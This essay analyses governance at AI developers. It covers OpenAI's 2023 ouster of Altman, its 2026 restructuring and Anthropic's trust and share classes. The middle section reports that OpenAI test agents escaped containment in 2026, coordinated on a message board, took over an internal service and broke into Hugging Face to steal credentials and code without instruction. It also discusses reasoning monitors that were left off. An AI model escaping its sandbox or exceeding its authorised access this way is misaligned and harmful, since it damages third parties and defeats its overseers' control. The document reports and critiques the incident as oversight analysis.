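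Toner, a director at the time, described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Robertson and Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, wrote that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was by then used to the board knowing little. McCauley, also a director, said OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed. She also said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

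The table also draws on two press accounts, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

| Complaint about Altman | Where the account comes from | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated the lawyers' view on whether a model needed safety review | Murati's testimony | Safety process |
| Told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Press account of what Toner learned | Safety process |
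| Left directors unaware of a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not approved | Press account | Safety process |
| Did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner's and McCauley's testimony | Board oversight |
| Misrepresented to another director whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley's testimony | Board oversight |
| Did not tell directors that he personally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund | Press account; Altman said he did not profit from it | Conflict of interest |
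| Told executives contradictory things | Murati's and Sutskever's testimony | Management |

The three complaints about safety processes are mainly about false or missing information, and none is about a model hurting anyone. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify on non-profit governance. He told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model proved safe. Schizer had to assume that Musk's version of the facts was correct, and the trial did not settle whether Altman had skipped a required review.

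### Altman's defence and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and had not tried to deceive the board. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who became chairman when Altman returned, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. However, Taylor was not on the board during the events that led to the dismissal.

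In December 2023, a committee of two new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The summary OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

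The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not mean the directors were wrong to dismiss him, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had accurately stated their reasons in public, which means that Altman's lack of candour was not a pretext.

The finding on safety is harder to reconcile with complaints about a safety board and a safety committee. Both are probably right, because the directors were worried about whether they could rely on Altman's reports, including those on safety processes, and not about a particular product. But part-time directors learn about dangers mostly from management, as Boeing's did, so they cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust management's reports.

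Outsiders cannot check the review because OpenAI has not released it, whereas Cruise published its law firm's report. Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep the findings from the jury and called OpenAI's account a one-sided summary, according to PYMNTS. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. A harsh finding against him would have called that agreement into question, although Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence.

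### From Friday to Tuesday

The announcement on Friday 17 November gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples that day or in the statement they issued on Sunday. They may have withheld examples partly because many came from Murati, who by then was running the company. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them.

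The directors had not warned Microsoft or the staff in advance, and WilmerHale found that the board had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer had some logic, because the non-profit existed to serve its mission and not to preserve a business, but it gave employees little reason to stay. According to Fortune (2023), Toner later said that the dismissal was meant to strengthen OpenAI, and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her reinstate Altman.

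On Sunday 19 November, after inconclusive talks about Altman's return, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Murati had told them she did not want to stay as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by backing it publicly, and testified that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati spent the night exchanging texts with Altman about his return. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. If that paraphrase was fair, at least some directors were concerned about more than his management style, but it may not have been, because she was by then arguing for his return.

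On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. The other three directors still supported the dismissal and formed a majority of the four-member board, but they risked losing most of OpenAI's staff.

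Employees also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. This probably influenced many of the employees who signed, but not all. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said he was trying to save the company. The number of signatures is therefore higher than the number of employees who thought the directors were wrong about Altman.

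Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff would have had much the same effect as a licence-and-hire deal. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so it needed only the staff, and it could hire them without the board's consent. The non-profit would have kept its models and formal authority over them, but few people who knew how to run or contain the models would have remained.

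The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Taylor and Summers joined D'Angelo on it. Altman and Taylor told employees in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. The old board won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs, and the new directors promised an independent review. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review ended.

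Musk's lawyer suggested at the trial that Altman would return only if the old directors left and Nadella approved the new ones, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft did suggest directors, but Lopatto (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted only one of them, well after the crisis.

### The merger proposal from that weekend

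Altman might also have lost control of OpenAI through a merger. According to Sutskever, Toner told the other directors on the Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, and for Anthropic to take over the leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He said he joined a call on which two of Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks soon ended. He opposed the merger but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

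A merger with Anthropic would have given the board a replacement management team and a second group of researchers, which might have made the staff's threat to leave less serious. It could also have put a competitor's executives in charge of OpenAI's models without a vote by OpenAI's investors or employees, although state officials who supervise charities would probably have wanted to examine the deal. The two sides apparently never agreed on terms, so it is unclear how much power the non-profit would have kept. Its board might have governed the combined company, or Anthropic's shareholders might have insisted on voting rights.

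The merger would not have removed Microsoft's leverage. OpenAI's employees could still have left for Microsoft, and OpenAI would still have relied on Microsoft for computing power. Anthropic's leaders might have ended up in charge of another company's model files with few of the engineers who had built them.

The proposal also raised a question about conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lawyer pointed to Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Daniela Amodei's husband. In October 2023 Toner also published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. None of this shows that Toner acted for Anthropic, but directors would normally want to discuss such links before negotiating a merger.

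### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from OpenAI's leadership and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the non-profit about $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

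Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, plus one against Microsoft for aiding the alleged breach. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits of these claims. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled his board or whether he was fit to run OpenAI. Even a ruling on the merits would have focused on promises about the non-profit. Altman's honesty would have mattered mainly to whether jurors believed his account of those promises.

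Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a factual question for the jury and substantial evidence supported its finding.

### Grounds, preparation and outside pressure

The directors relied on more than Sutskever's memo. Murati and two directors described being misled or left uninformed themselves, and a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving misconduct. Altman's supporters can argue that the board lacked grounds, and they are right that much of the memo was hearsay and that nobody had asked Altman for his side. Some of the complaints might have had innocent explanations, which an investigation could have brought out.

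The stronger case is that the directors had grounds but prepared badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Lopatto, who covered the trial, thought Toner and McCauley came across as amateurs, partly because they had not investigated first. Some witnesses blamed poor legal advice, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) said poor governance was the more likely cause.

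The directors had a reason to hurry. If Altman had learned of their plans and persuaded enough colleagues to remove Toner, the majority against him would have shrunk to three votes against two, and he would have kept his job if one of the three had changed their mind. This risk explains why they did not warn him, but not why they dismissed him before making sure Murati would defend the decision. Before the announcement, they could also have prepared examples to give the staff, with her agreement.

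Altman has partly supported the view that no board can dismiss a founder whom staff and funders back. In a 2024 podcast clip that Musk's lawyer played in court, he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a "governance failure". At the trial he added that the old board had formally fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors did cast those votes, but most of the company was ready to leave, so they had little choice about rehiring him or appointing their successors.

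One failed attempt does not prove that every such attempt would fail. GM installed new leaders at Cruise without a comparable revolt, but GM was also Cruise's main funder and wanted the change. OpenAI's directors had to act against the wishes of their largest funder, Microsoft, which could offer jobs to the whole staff. Better preparation would not have given the directors another source of money or computing power, but it might have helped them persuade more employees to stay, which would have given Microsoft more reason to work with a new chief executive.

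Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" at OpenAI and writes that the new directors are putting the company under more pressure to deliver returns to investors. Campbell testified that she was worried because the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley did not have the same experience in AI safety.

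## OpenAI in 2026: a containment failure under the new structure

OpenAI's ownership changed in October 2025 without a sale. Its non-profit parent, whose board had dismissed Sam Altman two years earlier, turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

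To restructure, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, and the two officials insisted on a different one. Delaware's conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement that neither side can end alone and that lets a San Francisco court settle disputes. Unlike the reported safety terms of DeepMind's sale, these conditions are public and someone outside the company can enforce them.

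### What the Foundation and its committee can do

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which it keeps unless its own board gives them up. Some of its directors form a Safety and Security Committee.

| Who | Power or right | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation board | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its special shares |
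| Foundation board | Can block a sale of the company or its material assets, or a change of mission | Same |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models; can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds | No stated power over executives' jobs |
| Committee chair | Attends the company's board meetings and receives its directors' information | No vote there |
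| California's attorney general | Gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, and can hire experts at its expense | No express veto |
| Delaware's attorney general | Gets advance notice of significant governance changes | No express veto |

The company's directors also have an unusual duty under which they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first plan.

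Neither attorney general's document mentions dismissing the chief executive. The company's board can dismiss him under the ordinary rules, and if it refuses, the Foundation can replace the company's directors. In the summer of 2026 the Foundation's power provided little additional check, because everyone on the company's board, including Altman, also sat on the Foundation's. The Foundation's board had only one other member, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee. If the company's directors had wanted to keep Altman, the Foundation could not have replaced them unless some of them had voted for their own removal.

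As chief executive, Altman, or someone designated in his place, also normally decides whether to release a model, Stokel-Walker explains. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for severe risks, a group of safety staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The committee can intervene, and Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said nobody had objected.

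Those delays were to releases, but the model that caused most of the trouble in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's approval right covers the company's actions "relating to safety and security", which could well include internal tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that right.

### The break-in and the warnings before it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and it had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, acting on their own over many steps, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They took credentials and copied private code, and no human had told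 them to do any of it.

Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that around 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report the company published with it on 26 August.

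| Date | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' message board; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required | The responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken control of an internal service | Leaders of incident response, who did not grasp that agents were communicating |
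| 7 July | Testing resumes | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected | Still apparently nobody |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Security staff, who then report to executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

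By 27 June, responders had traced the activity to agents using a message board, yet OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response still didn't know the message board existed on 5 July. At Cruise, senior executives knew the facts within hours and withheld them, whereas at OpenAI the warning apparently never reached that level. OpenAI accepts that it handled early signs badly and should have responded sooner to some of them.

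A second failure is harder to blame on junior staff. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of danger, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI has not identified who decided where to spend that money.

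OpenAI told the public within about a day of connecting its agent to the hack. *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) relayed a press report that the company had been slow to notice, and OpenAI's later timeline confirms this. OpenAI took another five weeks to give a full account. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), other AI executives demanded details in the meantime, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the investigation was continuing.

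OpenAI was slower to disclose other incidents. Its agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, which the company reportedly knew about for months and disclosed only after independent researchers had revealed it. On this account, the problem was a failure to disclose, rather than a failure to detect as in July. Around the end of September, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI has conceded it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

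### What the committee and the boards did

In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings, but did not mention what the committee had known before July. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that nobody outside the company could tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures or had any part in the decision to resume testing. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help oversee the company.

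These critics have a stake in the argument. Several work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI later that month. But their audit also credits OpenAI with keeping many of its promises, and OpenAI could easily publish the missing information.

The reviews that OpenAI published or supported focused more on its AI systems than on its managers. Its technical report covers the agents' behaviour and the security flaws, and OpenAI wrote in it that it was still separately examining how it responds to such incidents. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour, but OpenAI gave them access for only six days. Outside lawyers also helped with the response. None of this work produced a public judgement on named executives like the one Quinn Emanuel wrote about Cruise's.

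It is also unclear who ordered the pauses. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks it suspended one stage of training on models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run of that training until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions only to "we". The committee may have insisted on the pauses, or Altman may have acted unprompted, which would be to his credit.

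Part of the slowdown followed from OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, which had committed the company to pausing development at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, might be at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also voluntarily informed the White House of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

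By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged the model safe enough to release with stronger protections (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI broke its promise to write down the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. The protections may still be good, but a committee could check management's decision more easily against a standard that management had not devised for that particular model.

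OpenAI's new procedures address the failures of May and June fairly directly. The monitoring software must now cover all training and testing in which models at or above a set level of ability use tools. Its most serious alerts call in staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who must be told about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The published changes don't appear to require anyone to tell the committee about a serious alert. Standing reports of that kind helped Boeing's directors defeat their second lawsuit.

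On 9 September Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is also a senior adviser at the US government body that tests frontier models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

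In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He said his decision to join was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices.

Christiano's arrival meets one of Delaware's conditions, that within a year at least two Foundation directors should have no seat on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director, which read literally means someone already on the board in October 2025. Officials may well accept Christiano anyway, since he gives them the independence they wanted. OpenAI had added two other directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they sit on both boards, and each runs a company that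 is a significant OpenAI customer.

### The fired safety researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Forlini (2026) sets out both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

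OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. It later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

The researchers answered in a joint letter on 8 October. They denied telling The Information, a news site, about concerns that Astra would be hard to monitor, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though never in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department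 to remove it.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share more than the rules allow. Outsiders can't judge without the details, and the law probably won't force anyone to disclose them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who tell private outsiders.

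The dismissals matter for oversight whichever side is right. Directors depend on employees to tell them what management leaves out, and the three dismissed employees say their colleagues are now "afraid to speak". The Safety and Security Committee could have asked to see the evidence, since two of the three had worked on an investigation it was overseeing. There seems to be no public statement on whether it did.

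### Pressure from officials

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's leaders more bluntly than any other senior official. In a CNBC interview on 21 September, he called the incident "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). He was mainly arguing that AI companies should not be excused from liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports the same position. Bessent did not call for anyone's dismissal, and when the interviewer asked what the government would do, he deferred to an AI "czar" whom President Trump planned to appoint.

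Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in early September. He wrote to Altman that the company's leaders had been "reckless", accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its technical report, and complained that the outside investigators had seen little of what led to the attack. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he set a deadline of 1 October for OpenAI to provide internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley then invited Altman to testify on 30 September, but Altman declined.

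At that hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might apply. Criminal law fits less well, because it usually requires proof that a human intended the act. The day before, LASST had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

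Three other authorities are investigating. Alabama's attorney general began in August. The Federal Trade Commission is looking into safety practices at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the start of October as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to Nolan.

Bonta's inquiry may matter most for Altman, because Bonta's office also signed the memorandum. He can subpoena the messages that show who knew about the warnings. If they showed that OpenAI had withheld the warnings from its committee, he could argue in court that the company had broken the agreement. He still could not dismiss Altman himself. Unlike Cruise, OpenAI does not need a permit to operate, so no regulator can threaten it with the sanction that led to Kyle Vogt losing his job.

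### Whether anyone considered replacing Altman

No director appears to have said publicly that either board discussed replacing Altman or any other executive over the break-in, and OpenAI has not announced a review of its executives' conduct. This is only weak evidence that no discussion took place, since boards normally talk about a chief executive in private, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

The directors' public actions suggest they favoured keeping the chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said Christiano's appointment would strengthen oversight. Christiano wrote that the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the risks seriously and that he looked forward to working with them. The directors appear to have chosen to supervise the existing managers more closely. OpenAI's head of safety systems did leave, but he had announced his departure days before the break-in.

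### Whether the managers should stay to fix it

One argument for keeping OpenAI's leaders is that another staff revolt like the one in 2023 could drive away the engineers who are rebuilding its containment. Nothing published shows that Altman personally knew of the warnings in May and June. His company then delayed valuable work, admitted specific mistakes and let outsiders investigate the models. A test based on the break-in also suggests progress. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, targeted forbidden systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems, so a new chief executive would have inherited a problem that other developers share.

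But a chief executive is responsible for whether bad news reaches the top of the company. OpenAI had three warnings in about six weeks and resumed testing two days after the last one. As far as outsiders know, the managers who left its monitoring software off those tests now decide how much monitoring is enough. They also control most of what the committee hears. The 2023 complaints about Altman's candour give the board more reason than usual to check for itself.

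If dismissing a chief executive over containment counts as a safety matter, the special duty of the company's directors bars them from weighing a fall in the share price or the stock market listing that OpenAI is reportedly planning. They could still consider whether researchers would leave for a less careful competitor, because that affects the mission. OpenAI has not explained how broadly it reads "safety and security", and no court seems to have ruled on it. Shareholders would struggle to win an oversight claim against a board with an active safety committee.

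The public evidence doesn't prove that Altman should be dismissed or that he handled the risk adequately. The directors could find out more without removing anyone. OpenAI's Foundation could hire a law firm, as Cruise and GM did, to establish who saw the warnings, who left the monitoring off and what the committee heard. Kolter and Christiano are the obvious directors to run the inquiry, because neither sits on the company's board. Christiano would be better placed to lead it, because Kolter was already chairing the committee when the warnings came.

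## Anthropic: a trust that appoints most of the board

At OpenAI, nearly the same people sat on the company's board and on the board meant to control it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar power to outsiders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the directors, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic has not been sold, and there has been no known attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But to list its shares in November 2026, the company had to disclose who holds power over a sale or the chief executive's dismissal.

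### The trustees

Anthropic designed the trust to have five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust had four trustees in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat fell vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

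The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which pays nothing and never expires. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the trustees would be able to elect more directors over time. They can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors. In April 2026, they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

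The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They also cannot give orders to the directors they appoint, who owe their duties to the company. If the trustees dislike what a director does, their remedy is to replace that person.

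### The founders' share

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of share for Amodei and his six co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the final structure, which has five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
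|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors |

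"General matters" include electing the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders also each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, so their combined votes exceed 50.1%. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

A majority of the founders, not Amodei alone, decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders, who otherwise cannot outvote the founders, would decide the matter. The share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

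### Dismissing the chief executive

Only the board can dismiss Amodei as chief executive. If all seven directors attend, four votes are enough, so the four directors appointed by the trust could dismiss him without the founders' support.

In October 2026, however, the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter before the listing. The trust had appointed Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

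If those six had split evenly, Amodei would have kept his job, because a tied motion fails. The charter let the chief executive break ties except where he had a conflict of interest, but he would not have needed that power. The three directors outside the trust's control could also have prevented a vote by staying away, which would have left the board one short of its normal quorum. The trust could have removed both obstacles by filling its empty seat.

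If the directors appointed by the trust refused to dismiss Amodei, the trustees could replace them with people more willing to do so. This would take longer than an ordinary board vote, because the trustees would have to find new directors, who would then have to judge the evidence themselves.

Unlike Elon Musk at SpaceX, the founders cannot formally block either route, because their share carries no vote on the trust's directors. But they could keep Amodei on the board after his dismissal. He would also keep his shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 listing price in *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026).

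The larger danger for the trust is probably a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. If the directors dismissed Amodei over safety, they would need other senior people to run the company, and the most obvious candidates are his co-founders.

### Selling the company

Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the votes. The trust's directors could therefore block a merger in the board vote if all four of their seats were filled, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. The public shareholders could not force a sale that either group opposed.

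It is less clear whether the trust itself has a veto. Under the charter before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. loops thinks the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block major decisions. Both accounts could be right if the trust does so through the board, but its private agreement might contain a separate veto.

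The notice about models could be valuable by itself, because the trustees would at least learn of a licence-and-hire deal before a covered model left the company.

| Form of deal | Approval normally needed | What happens to the trust's power |
|---|---|---|
| Full merger into the buyer | Board and general vote | Ends, unless the buyer recreates it |
| Triangular merger, with Anthropic surviving | Board and general vote | Continues only if the merger leaves the Class T share in place |
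| Purchase of Class A shares from investors | Each seller | Unchanged |
| Sale of all assets | Board and general vote | Continues over a company without its models |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Usually the board | Continues over a company that may have lost its key staff |

Merger terms can convert or cancel the acquired company's shares. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Whether a similar clause would protect the trust in a merger depends on how the clause is worded, because Delaware courts distinguish between amending a charter directly and changing share rights through a merger.

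Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to another holder. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. This requirement would help if an unsuitable holder obtained only that share. It would help less if someone bought the whole company, because the buyer could normally appoint a new board and amend the charter.

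### Changing the trust's powers

When Anthropic created the trust, it included what it called a failsafe, which let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Critics objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the required majorities, and worried that a few large investors might reach them. According to Bilanz, Anthropic had still not disclosed the trust's terms on 22 October 2026, four days before it filed the prospectus.

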